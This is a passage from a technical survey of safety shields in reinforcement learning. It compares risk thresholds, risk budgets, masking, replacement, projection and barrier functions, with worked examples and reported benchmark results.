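Even with these savings, computing the shield for the largest maze took more than five hours, mostly on situations the agent would never meet. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) moved the calculation to run time. They observe that many agents don't have to decide at every step. A service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until the next crossing, so the shield can evaluate the options there while the robot is on its way.

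In their example, a robot shares a small grid of corridors with another robot. As soon as the first robot leaves a crossing, the shield starts analysing the next one, and it has the answer ready when the robot arrives. The second robot will also have moved by then, so the shield has to consider every position that robot could have reached. For each option, the shield builds a small MDP of the near future and computes the least probability of a collision within $k$ steps. It then applies a relative threshold, as Jansen and colleagues did.

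Unlike model predictive shielding, the online shield evaluates all the options and lets the agent pick any that pass. This takes more computation, with no upper limit on how long it takes. The extended version of the paper, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), therefore recommends the method only where the agent can safely wait for an answer. If every state requires a decision, there is almost no time to compute, and the small models also grow too large. The paper also advises choosing a $k$ greater than the number of steps between neighboring decisions, since otherwise the agent could arrive at a crossing where every option is dangerous.

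The test case was a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, which has too many states to analyze exhaustively in advance. The 2020 experiments showed that the shield could be computed fast enough for play. In the 2022 experiments, shielded agents performed better during learning in every setting.

### Two thresholds compared in training

Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 tool allows an action if its risk does not exceed an absolute threshold. If no action in a state meets the threshold, they call the state dangerous, and the tool allows only the actions with the lowest risk. In lane 1 of the icy path, a threshold of 0.05 would allow the robot only to move away from the lava. The designer can choose to measure risk over a set horizon or over unlimited time.

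They tried the tool on a grid much like the icy path, where the agent has to reach a goal past a lava pool and slips north or south with probability 0.1 on certain tiles. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into the lava. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train agents with a threshold of 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. They measured risk over unlimited time, which is possible here because the agent can leave the ice.

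Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava that depended on the threshold, and both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents also fell a few times, as expected when the threshold is above zero.

In a second grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield assumed a worst-case opponent and used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The tool lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to address this limitation.

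### Why small risks add up

A threshold of 1% sounds like a promise that at most 1% of runs will end badly, but it applies to each decision separately. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces a choice between a safe detour and a shortcut with a 1% chance of a crash. If it survives the shortcut, it is back in a state from which it could avoid all further risk. The shortcut's risk is therefore exactly 1% every time, and a shield with a 1% threshold allows it every time. An agent that takes it at each of 100 steps stays safe with probability

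$$
0.99^{100} \approx 0.366,
$$

so it crashes in more than 63% of runs.

The shield's calculation is correct, but it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, and nothing makes the agent do so. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate safety with high probability.

A designer who knows the length of the run could divide the total allowed risk equally among the steps. To keep the chance of a crash below 1% over 100 steps, the shield could limit each step to a risk of about 0.01%. But this shield would never allow the shortcut, even to an agent that would take it only once and stay within the 1% limit.

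Heck and colleagues give a small example in which whether a shield should allow an action depends on the agent's earlier choices. An agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. In the third, its only action also carries a 10% chance. The limit for the whole run is 20%. Taking one of the two optional risks gives a total of $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, which is within the limit, but taking both gives $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. The shield should therefore allow the risky action in the second state only if the agent declined it in the first, and a shield that looks only at the current state cannot apply this rule.

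### A risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by adding a number $q$ to the state. They call it the safety level, and it works like a budget: the probability of disaster that the agent may still incur from here on. At the start, $q$ equals the limit $p$ for the whole run. With each action, the agent also chooses a new level $q(s')$ for every possible successor, subject to two conditions:

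$$
\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
q(s') \ge \beta(s') .
$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from $s'$ over an unlimited time. The first condition keeps the average risk the agent assigns to the next states within its current allowance. The second prevents the agent from assigning a state a risk level too low for any policy to achieve. At least one action is always permitted, because the safest action satisfies both conditions if the agent sets each $q(s')$ to $\beta(s')$.

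In the three-state example, the agent starts with a level of $q = 0.2$. If it takes the first optional risk, there is a 10% chance of disaster, where the level has to be 1. The level $q_1$ in the second state must therefore satisfy $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\, q_1 \le 0.2$, so it can be at most 0.111. The second optional risk requires a level of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent declines the first risk, it still has a level of 0.2 in the second state and can take the second risk.

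We can prove the guarantee by induction on $n$, by showing that from a state with level $q$, the chance of a disaster within $n$ steps is at most $q$. For $n = 0$, the chance is 0 if the state is safe. If the state is unsafe, $\beta$ is 1, and therefore so is $q$. If the claim holds for $n$ steps, then the chance within $n+1$ steps is at most the average of the successors' levels, which is at most $q$ by the first condition. The claim therefore holds for every $n$, so the bound applies to the whole run.

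Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy in the enlarged problem earns as much reward as the best policy of any kind that respects the limit. This result requires the exact values of $\beta$. The usual iteration approaches them from below, which would understate the risk, so the researchers use a variant that computes a close upper bound. The reward is then close to the best possible, provided some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

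The proofs assume finitely many states and known probabilities for everything that affects safety, though the rewards may be unknown. The limit $p$ on the probability of disaster applies to each run, during training and afterwards, so with $p = 0.05$ up to one training run in twenty may still end in disaster.

The researchers combined the method with PPO and tested it on grid worlds with bombs or lava, a media-streaming task and a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost and more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed within them throughout training and earned more reward in every environment than two standard algorithms with cost limits, constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian version of PPO. Both of these learned to stay within the limit but not to do the task well, perhaps because such strict limits slow them down.

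The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO without a safety limit, but the difference was large on a map where the direct route passes close to lava and the safe one crosses a bridge. Ordinary PPO found the direct route at once, while the shielded agent needed time to find the bridge. The enlarged problem is also harder because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as where to go.

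### What a shield cannot know

The budget method changes the learning problem because the agent has to choose safety levels. Heck and colleagues asked what a shield can guarantee for the whole run if it leaves the agent as it is and only approves or replaces its choices. For absolute safety, a shield can be correct and also never interfere with a safe agent. They prove that, for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, a shield cannot in general do both.

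Their proof uses an environment that sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the probability of disaster may not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room meets this limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always ends in disaster. If the shield allows the fatal action in the left room, it must block the fatal action in the right room, and so it interferes with the policy that is fatal only on the right. If it blocks the fatal action in the left room, it interferes with the policy that is fatal only on the left. The shield observes one run at a time, but whether the policy is safe depends on what the agent would have done in the other room.

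A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the paths the agent did not take. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those paths. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each amount by the probability of reaching that point, and intervenes when the total exceeds the allowance. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it would allow the fatal action in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behavior on the other paths. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

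Heck and colleagues' best compromise is a shield that becomes more permissive between episodes. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it reviews the choices it blocked and adds one to its permitted list if even the worst policy under the longer list would stay within the limit. In the two-room example, if the agent first tries the fatal action on the left, the shield blocks it that time, permits it from the next episode on, and never permits the one on the right. The order in which the agent tries actions therefore determines which policies the shield favors. Updating the list during an episode would break the guarantee, because the shield could then approve the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered.

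The experiments covered 36 combinations of four small models with between 15 and 87,000 states, three kinds of agent and three limits. Under the additive threshold rule, the probability of failure exceeded the limit in 12 of them. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, for instance, the rule allowed every action a reward-seeking agent chose, and the agent failed with probability 0.479. The growing shield kept that agent's failure probability at 0.010 while allowing 79% of its choices.

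The growing shield's gain in freedom over a classical one varied widely. For a reward-seeking agent in a slippery corridor with a limit of 0.1, the share of allowed choices rose from 2% to 20%. For an agent that flew a delivery drone at random, the share did not rise. The shield has to store the agent's past choices, which took up to about 430 megabytes, but it answered at least 700 queries per second. Like the budget method, it depends on knowing the transition probabilities, and Heck and colleagues assume a complete model of the environment.

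## Replacing a blocked action, and the effect on learning

When a shield rejects an action, the agent still has to take some action, and the learning algorithm has to record what happened. Two shields that use the same safe set and block the same actions can produce very different agents if they differ in how they choose the replacement or what the algorithm records.

### Masking, replacement and projection

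*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts methods with hard guarantees by how they handle unsafe actions. Masking, which is pre-emptive shielding, removes unsafe actions from the agent's options. Replacement and projection are post-posed shielding. Replacement substitutes a safe action for the agent's unsafe choice, while projection changes that choice to the nearest safe action. Projection suits continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust.

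In the earlier example, the drone in cell 4A is free to move north or west, but east leads into a building. Suppose its policy picks north with probability 0.3, west with 0.1 and east with 0.6. The table shows how often the drone then moves in each direction.

| Method | North | West | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Masking | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
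| Replacement with a fixed backup, west | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |

Masking divides each safe action's probability by the total probability of all safe actions, so north stays three times as likely as west. Random replacement splits the blocked probability equally among the safe actions, which makes the agent explore more. A fixed backup makes the drone go west most of the time, although west has the lowest probability under its policy. Projection has no row in the table because no compass direction is naturally nearest to east.

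An agent that uses Q-learning has to apply the mask in two places. It chooses only among safe actions, and it must also leave unsafe ones out when it updates its estimates. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the new target for the value of the action is

$$
r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s', a').
$$

If the maximum included unsafe actions, an action the agent can never try would keep its initial value. If that value is 0 and every safe action in $s'$ is worth $-5$, the agent would overrate $s'$ and keep returning to it.

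With continuous actions, a car's control might range from $-1$ (full braking) to $1$ (full throttle), with a current safe range of $-1$ to $0.5$. Projection changes 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves 0.4 unchanged. Random replacement draws a number from the whole safe range, so a request for strong throttle may result in hard braking.

Krasowski and colleagues knew of no way to mask continuous actions, so they proposed one that scales the full range of actions down to a safe range. It requires both ranges to have the same center, which in this example leaves only $-0.5$ to $0.5$. An action of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and 0.4, which was already safe, becomes 0.2. The car can no longer brake fully, even though full braking is safe.

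Masking also needs more information than replacement. To mask actions, the shield has to find a large part of the safe actions in every state, because an agent with only one or two verified actions has too little to explore. Replacement only needs a check of the proposed action and one backup known to be safe. When computing the set of safe actions takes too long, Krasowski and colleagues consider a backup controller the only feasible option.

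### Barrier functions

Projection requires a condition on actions that a computer can solve quickly. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, obtain one from a control barrier function. This is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The shield requires every step to satisfy

$$
h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\, h(s_t),
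$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The value of $h$ works like a safety margin, and a single step may use up at most the fraction $\eta$ of it. If $h(s_0) \ge 0$, then $h(s_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t h(s_0) \ge 0$ at every later time, so the agent never leaves the set.

A smaller $\eta$ makes the shield intervene earlier and more gently, as the car on the cliff road shows. Its value function $10 - x - v(v-1)/2$, the room left after the hardest possible braking, can serve as the margin $h$. At $x = 3$, $v = 3$ the margin is 4. Braking keeps it at 4, keeping the same speed reduces it to 1, and accelerating reduces it to $-3$. With $\eta = 1$ the next margin only has to be non-negative, which is the ordinary shield rule, so the car may keep its speed. With $\eta = 0.5$ the next margin has to be at least 2, so the car has to brake.

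The distance to the cliff, $10 - x$, would not work as a barrier function, because at $x = 10$, $v = 3$ it is zero and no action keeps it from becoming negative. A valid $h$ must leave the agent an acceptable action in every state of the set, a condition the winning region satisfies. Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer supplies such a function, and acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

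Their model of the motion has a known part and an unknown part:

$$
s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t).
$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ form the nominal model, the engineers' best description of how the system moves by itself and how it responds to the control. This model may be inaccurate, for example because it ignores friction. The term $d$ is the nominal model's error. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns an estimate and its uncertainty, learns $d$ from the recorded motion. For each state, it gives a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, and the shield assumes that the true error lies within $k$ standard deviations of the mean. With $k = 2$, this holds with about 95% probability.

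At every step, the shield takes the learner's proposal $u$ and solves a small optimization problem for the correction $a$. Cheng and colleagues use linear barrier functions, $h(s) = p^\top s + q$, which gives

$$
\min_{a,\,\varepsilon}\ \|a\| + K\varepsilon
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
p^\top\big(f(s) + g(s)(u + a) + \mu(s)\big) - k\,|p|^\top \sigma(s) + q \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(s) - \varepsilon .
$$

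The left side of the constraint is the lowest value of $h$ that the shield predicts for the next step. The corrected action $u + a$ must also stay within the motor's limits. Those limits can make the condition impossible to meet, so $\varepsilon$ relaxes it. The weight $K$ is around $10^{12}$, so the solver makes $\varepsilon$ positive only when no allowed action meets the condition. In that case, the agent gets the action that violates the condition least. If $\varepsilon$ never exceeds a maximum $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the agent provably stays, with high probability, in the slightly larger set where $h(s) \ge -\varepsilon_{\max}/\eta$.

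In a one-dimensional example, a robot at position $s = 6$ must stay below 10, so its margin is $h = 10 - s = 4$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the next margin must be at least 2, so the robot may move at most 2. If the learner proposes 3 and the nominal model is exact, the correction is $-1$. Now suppose the robot is estimated from data to slide an extra $0.5 \pm 0.3$ per step. The largest allowed move drops to 1.2, and the correction becomes $-1.8$. When more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.1, the largest allowed move rises to 1.4.

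Such a correction does not by itself improve the learner. If the learner proposes driving into an obstacle and the shield steers around it, the next update still starts from the policy that proposed the collision. Cheng and colleagues therefore add all earlier corrections to the policy, so that learning continues from the agent's corrected behavior. Storing every earlier policy would be impractical, so they train a second neural network to imitate the sum of the corrections. An error in that network cannot make the agent unsafe, because the optimization problem still checks the final action.

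They tested the method in simulation with two learning algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The first task was to balance a pendulum while keeping it within 1 radian of vertical. The nominal model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. With the shield, the pendulum never left the safe range during training, and both algorithms quickly came close to the best possible controller. Without it, both strayed far outside the range while learning, and they found a good controller more slowly and less reliably.

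In the second task, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel in congested traffic. The barrier function enforced a 2-meter gap. The agent's model left out the drag on its own car and was inaccurate about the neighboring drivers, and every car's acceleration was noisy. The shielded cars had no violations, while almost all unshielded trials had collisions, even late in training. TRPO also learned faster with the shield. DDPG never found a good driving policy with or without it, but the shielded version still kept its distance, so safety did not depend on learning a good policy.

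These results hold for a safe set with straight edges and a moderately inaccurate nominal model. Krasowski and colleagues add that barrier functions are hard to find when obstacles move. They describe another projection method, based on model predictive control. A solver searches for a sequence of actions that ends in an invariant set and whose first action is as close as possible to the learner's. If it finds none, the agent continues with the previous plan. Bastani's shield simulates one fixed retreat after the proposed action, while this solver looks for the retreat that requires the smallest change to the proposed action.

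### What to record after an override

Suppose the drone in 4A proposes east, the shield sends it west, and it receives a reward of $-1$ for the time the move took. The learning algorithm can update the value of west as usual, since the drone did go west. It is less obvious what to do with the value of east.

Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options. The agent can assign east a punishment, say $-10$, and so learn to avoid it in 4A without hitting the building. Or it can credit east with the reward the agent actually received, $-1$. East then has the same effect as west in that cell, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

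Both options require the shield to stay on after training. With credited rewards, the final policy may well propose east and depend on the shield to replace it. With punishments, the agent learns to avoid only the unsafe actions it proposed often enough during training, so the final policy may still propose others.

With the ranked lists described earlier, the shield can replace a blocked action with the agent's next safe choice. If the agent submits east, north, west, and east is unsafe but north is safe, the drone goes north. The shield picks an action by itself only if every action on the list is unsafe.

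Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a replaced action for learning. The agent can store the proposed action with the reward it received, the proposed action with a penalty added to that reward, the executed action, or both the penalized proposal and the executed action. The best choice depends partly on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes that the recorded actions came from its current policy, so recording the shield's action breaks that assumption. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose.

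### When a shielded agent still converges

Many learning algorithms are proven to converge to the best policy in an ordinary MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that these proofs also apply to shielded agents, because the shield and the environment together form a larger MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. For a pre-emptive shield, this MDP is the original process with the unsafe actions removed.

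For a shield that replaces actions, let $\rho(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the shield substitutes $b$ in state $s$, where $s$ now includes the state of the shield. Krasowski and colleagues write the new transition probabilities as

$$
P'(s' \mid s,a) =
\begin{cases}
P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is safe in } s \\
\sum_{b} \rho(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,b) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
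$$

The rewards change in the same way. An unsafe proposal is an action with unusual consequences, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one.

The first of the argument's two conditions is that the rule for choosing replacements must not change over time. The rule may depend on the state and on the list the agent submitted, but the same state and list must always produce the same probabilities. Several shields described earlier do not meet this condition while they are still changing, such as the one by Heck and colleagues that permits more actions after each episode. Cheng and colleagues' shield also changes as its Gaussian process collects data.

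The agent must also be able to observe the shield's state. In the water tank example, suppose the level is 50 liters and the agent proposes opening the valve. The shield allows this if the valve closed ten seconds ago, but not if it closed one second ago. An agent that sees only the water level gets different results from the same action in what looks like the same state, and how often each occurs depends on its earlier choices. The process is then no longer Markov from the agent's point of view. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the agent doesn't need to observe the shield's state if the requirement concerns only the current state and the agent's latest observation determines the state of the abstraction.

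Under the formula for $P'$, an unsafe proposal leads to a mixture of the results of safe actions, so some safe action is always at least as good. The agent can propose that action directly and avoid the punishment without losing any reward. So in principle, punishing overridden proposals does not lower the best achievable reward, unlike the general penalties for accidents discussed at the start.

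The convergence theorem, however, assumes unlimited training, and algorithms that use large neural networks usually lack such a proof even without a shield. The theorem does not rule out slow learning, or the inferior paths that some shielded robots settled on in the 15×9 grid.

### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor at a target position despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All the shields relied on a precomputed set of states within which the agent can always remain.

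The published version covers five learning algorithms and concludes that replacement worked best on average and that penalizing overridden actions improved training further. The figures below come from the preprint, which covers four algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, deep Q-learning (DQN) and twin-delayed DDPG (TD3), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Each configuration had five training runs.

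The pendulum task was too easy to distinguish the methods. Even unshielded agents committed no violations once trained, and nearly every configuration reached almost the same reward. The exceptions were PPO agents that used projection and recorded the executed action. With continuous actions, such an agent scored $-1.14$, while most others scored about $-0.07$, and the shield still corrected its actions on 76% of steps.

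The quadrotor experiment was more informative. The table shows the average reward after training (0 is the best possible) and, in brackets, the share of steps on which the shield intervened.

| Method | Record after an override | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | proposed action | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Projection | proposed action with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |
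| Projection | executed action | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| Random replacement | proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Random replacement | proposed action with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Random replacement | executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| Backup controller | proposed action | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
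| Backup controller | proposed action with penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| Masking | proposed action | −0.43 (57%) | −0.25 (28%) | −0.16 (3%) |

No shielded agent violated safety. Without a shield, PPO with continuous actions had a violation rate of 0.94 and a reward of $-0.86$. PPO with discrete actions learned to fly safely without a shield and earned a reward of $-0.11$, matching the best shielded version. Its training was still risky, since nothing prevented accidents.

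What the agent recorded mattered at least as much as how the shield enforced its check. Recording the executed action ruined PPO, as the theory of on-policy learning predicts, but did not harm TD3. A PPO agent trained this way gets little information about its unsafe proposals, so it keeps making them. Penalties usually reduced shield interventions, sometimes from nearly half of all steps to almost none.

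The ranking of the three methods is less certain. Masking came first with TD3 but close to last with continuous PPO, possibly because its symmetric range excludes many safe actions. Many of the differences are also smaller than the spread between test episodes, which was often about 0.1. In both tasks the target lies in the middle of the safe set, so an agent that performs well is automatically safe. The ranking could change in a task where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set.

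### Projection inside the policy or the environment

Projection did worse than replacement in several of these comparisons. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study a likely reason, which they call action aliasing, where projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. When the car's safe range ends at 0.5, the proposals 0.6, 0.8 and 1 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell from the reward that 0.6 was closer to being safe.

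This matters for actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks. The critic estimates how good an action is, and the actor, which is the policy, adjusts its actions to raise that estimate. Suppose the best action is 0.2 and the actor proposes 0.8. The actor should lower its action, but what it learns depends on where the designer placed the projection.

If the projection is part of the environment, the critic evaluates the proposed action. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 0.5 the same value, so the actor would get no direction to move in there. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the executed action, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change that action. Above 0.5, changing the proposal doesn't change the executed action, so the actor gets no direction here either. With several control variables, the actor loses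 only the direction that points straight back to the safe set and can still move along the set's edge.

The problem is worse when the projection is inside the policy, because the projection itself then removes a direction from the gradient. When the projection is in the environment, that direction is missing only if the critic is accurate. In practice critics have errors, which can leave enough slope for the actor to escape.

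Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both designs. The two designs also produce identical updates at every step for algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states. The choice therefore matters mainly for algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3.

In the environment design, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, $w\,\|u - u_{\text{safe}}\|^2$, from the reward. The penalty grows with the distance between the proposed action and the executed one, which restores the missing slope, since 0.6 now receives a smaller penalty than 0.8. In the policy design, earlier work added the same distance directly to the actor's loss. This pulls a proposal back only to the edge of the safe range, at 0.5, and ignores the long-term effects of unsafe proposals. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future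 penalties and can move the actor's proposals into the interior of the safe set.

They tested TD3 on the pendulum, the quadrotor, a navigation task in which an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, and the control of a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return, where higher is better. For the three remedies, it shows the return with the best of four values of $w$.

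| Task | In the environment | With penalty | In the policy | With distance term | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, placing the projection in the policy was clearly worse than placing it in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the two designs were close. Some training runs failed to converge. With a suitable remedy, the policy design matched or beat the penalized environment design on every task. Of the remedies, the penalty critic did best where good performance and safety coincide, and the simpler distance term did best in the navigation task, where the best safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set.

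The policy design took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to train as the environment design, because the algorithm has to differentiate through an optimization problem at each update. The environment design also needs no change to the learning algorithm. It is the sensible starting point for most designers, and Markgraf and colleagues call it a strong baseline.

### Choosing a replacement by its predicted value

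A random replacement or a fixed backup takes no account of the agent's task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement by its expected reward instead. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also stores a model of the environment and practices on simulated steps. Their shield uses that stored model as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent's current policy would stay safe for the next $N$ steps. If so, the agent acts as usual.
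2. If not, the shield copies the agent's value estimates for all the states it could soon reach.
3. It simulates many steps from those states, correcting every unsafe action as a real shield would, and updates the copied estimates with the results.
4. The agent takes the action that looks best in the updated copy, with an occasional random choice. A final check replaces that action if it is unsafe.

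The shield leaves the original estimates unchanged because the obstacle may be temporary. If the shield changed them, the agent might go on avoiding a route long after it reopened. Safety depends entirely on the final check, so a poor prediction can only reduce reward. The planner by Banerjee and colleagues applies much the same idea to continuous motion.

The tests took place after training, in small grid worlds that differed from the training ones. In one grid, new obstacles blocked the route the agent knew. An unshielded agent ran into them. A shield whose backup action was to stop kept the agent safe but left it stuck in front of the obstacle forever. With the predictive shield at $N = 0$, the agent got caught in a loop. With $N = 1$, it found a way around, and its paths were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible.

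In the other grid, a gate on the usual route stayed closed until the third step. The shield that stops the agent did best, because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. With the predictive shield at $N = 1$, the agent took 6% more steps than necessary. An agent retrained in the new grid took 35% more, because it had learned to avoid the gate. Jin and colleagues point out that the ranking would change if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, because a detour would then be better.

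Looking further ahead shortened the paths slightly but took more time. In the grid with new obstacles, computation time rose from 1.2 seconds per step with $N = 1$ to 1.8 seconds with $N = 2$. The proof that the method finds the best path assumes a complete model, obstacles that do not move and a horizon that covers every state the agent can reach. The experiments do not show how such a shield affects an agent that is still learning.

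### Does the agent come to rely on its shield?

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a mistake may never learn to avoid it. Its trained policy could keep proposing dangerous actions, which the agent would carry out if the shield failed or somebody removed it.

Some shield designs prevent the agent from learning to avoid unsafe actions. An agent that credits an unsafe action with the reward of its replacement has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues see no problem in that, because the shield always replaces the action with a safe one. A masked agent never tries the forbidden actions, so its preferences among them stay roughly as they were at the start. If an operator removed the mask, the agent might choose any of them.

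In other cases the agent comes to rely less on the shield. In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the first policy was so poor that the shield held the pendulum at the edge of the safe range. By the last round of training, the shield no longer made any corrections, because the policy, which by then included the earlier corrections, was already safe. Most agents in the pendulum benchmark also ended with an intervention rate of zero.

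The strongest evidence that reliance on the shield can persist comes from Markgraf and colleagues, who counted interventions with and without penalties. Each row of the table shows results for the environment design at one penalty weight. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is an algorithm with a random policy.

| Task and algorithm | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, penalty | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty |
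|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 | 1 | −177.1 | −32.9 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 200 | 64 | −66.1 | −50.3 |
| Building, A2C | 17 | 2 | −14.1 | −13.4 |
| Building, TD3 | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −23.1 |
| Navigation, TD3 | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Navigation, A2C | 57 | 100 | −19.5 | −50.2 |

Without a penalty, the trained quadrotor needed a correction on almost every step. Penalties greatly reduced these corrections and also improved the flying. In the building task, they eliminated corrections entirely for TD3 but lowered its return. An agent that carries out its chosen actions exactly can avoid the penalty without sacrificing return, but one that adds random noise to its actions while learning will sometimes exceed the safe limit, so it may learn to stay farther from that limit than necessary.

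In the navigation task, the penalties increased interventions and lowered returns. Smaller weights did less harm but barely reduced the interventions. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a conflict between the task and safety, since the shortest path to the goal passes close to the obstacles. Placing the projection in the policy and adding the distance term roughly halved the interventions, from 82 to 44, and also raised the return.

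The number of interventions is only an indirect measure of reliance on the shield. It counts a proposed action slightly outside the safe range the same as one that heads straight for a wall, and the robot in the navigation task has good reason to stay near the limit. A more direct test would be to switch off the shield in a simulator after training and count the accidents.

If a shield is correct and always on, an agent that needs it at every step is as safe as one that never does. But when the shield's model or sensors fail, an agent that needed few interventions still has a policy that is mostly safe by itself, while the unpenalized quadrotor has nothing else to keep it in the safe set. A designer who expects such failures has a reason to use penalties even where they reduce reward, and to keep recording how often the shield intervenes after training.

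## When the next state cannot be predicted exactly

How much a shield can guarantee depends on how much the designer knows about the next state. The designer may know the exact next state, a set of states certain to contain it, the probability of each possible next state, or only an estimate learned from data.

| What the designer knows | When the shield allows an action | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
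| The exact successor | The successor is in the winning region | No violation |
| A set certain to contain the successor | Every state in the set is in the winning region | No violation, but the winning region is smaller |
| The probability of each successor | The risk is within a limit | A limit on the chance of a violation, if the shield tracks risk over the whole run |
| An estimate from data | The estimate passes one of the tests above | The matching guarantee, if the estimate is right |

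As in the water tank example, a shield can rule out violations without predicting the next state exactly, provided that its set of possible successors includes every state that could come next.

Estimating the model adds the risk that the model is wrong. Suppose a statistical method produces a correct model with probability $1-\delta$, and a shield built on a correct model keeps the chance of a violation in a run below $p$. The overall chance of a violation in a run is then at most $\delta + p$, or 10% if both are 5%. The agent faces the risk $p$ afresh in each run, but $\delta$ is the chance that the data were misleading, in which case every run uses the same faulty shield.

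### The price of a safety margin

The braking car described earlier always moved forward by exactly its new speed. Suppose the road is now wet, and the car may slip one extra unit in every step in which it moves. A car that brakes from speed $v \ge 1$ makes $v-1$ more moves before it stops and may slip in each of them, so it is certain to stop in time only if

$$
x + \frac{v(v-1)}{2} + (v-1) \le 10 .
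$$

This shrinks the winning region from 45 states to 39, which affects driving more than you would expect from losing six states. The table gives the largest position from which the shield lets the car move at each speed.

| Speed of the move | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | nowhere |

On the wet road, the shield never lets the car reach or hold its top speed. If the designer allows for slips of up to two units, the winning region shrinks to 34 states.

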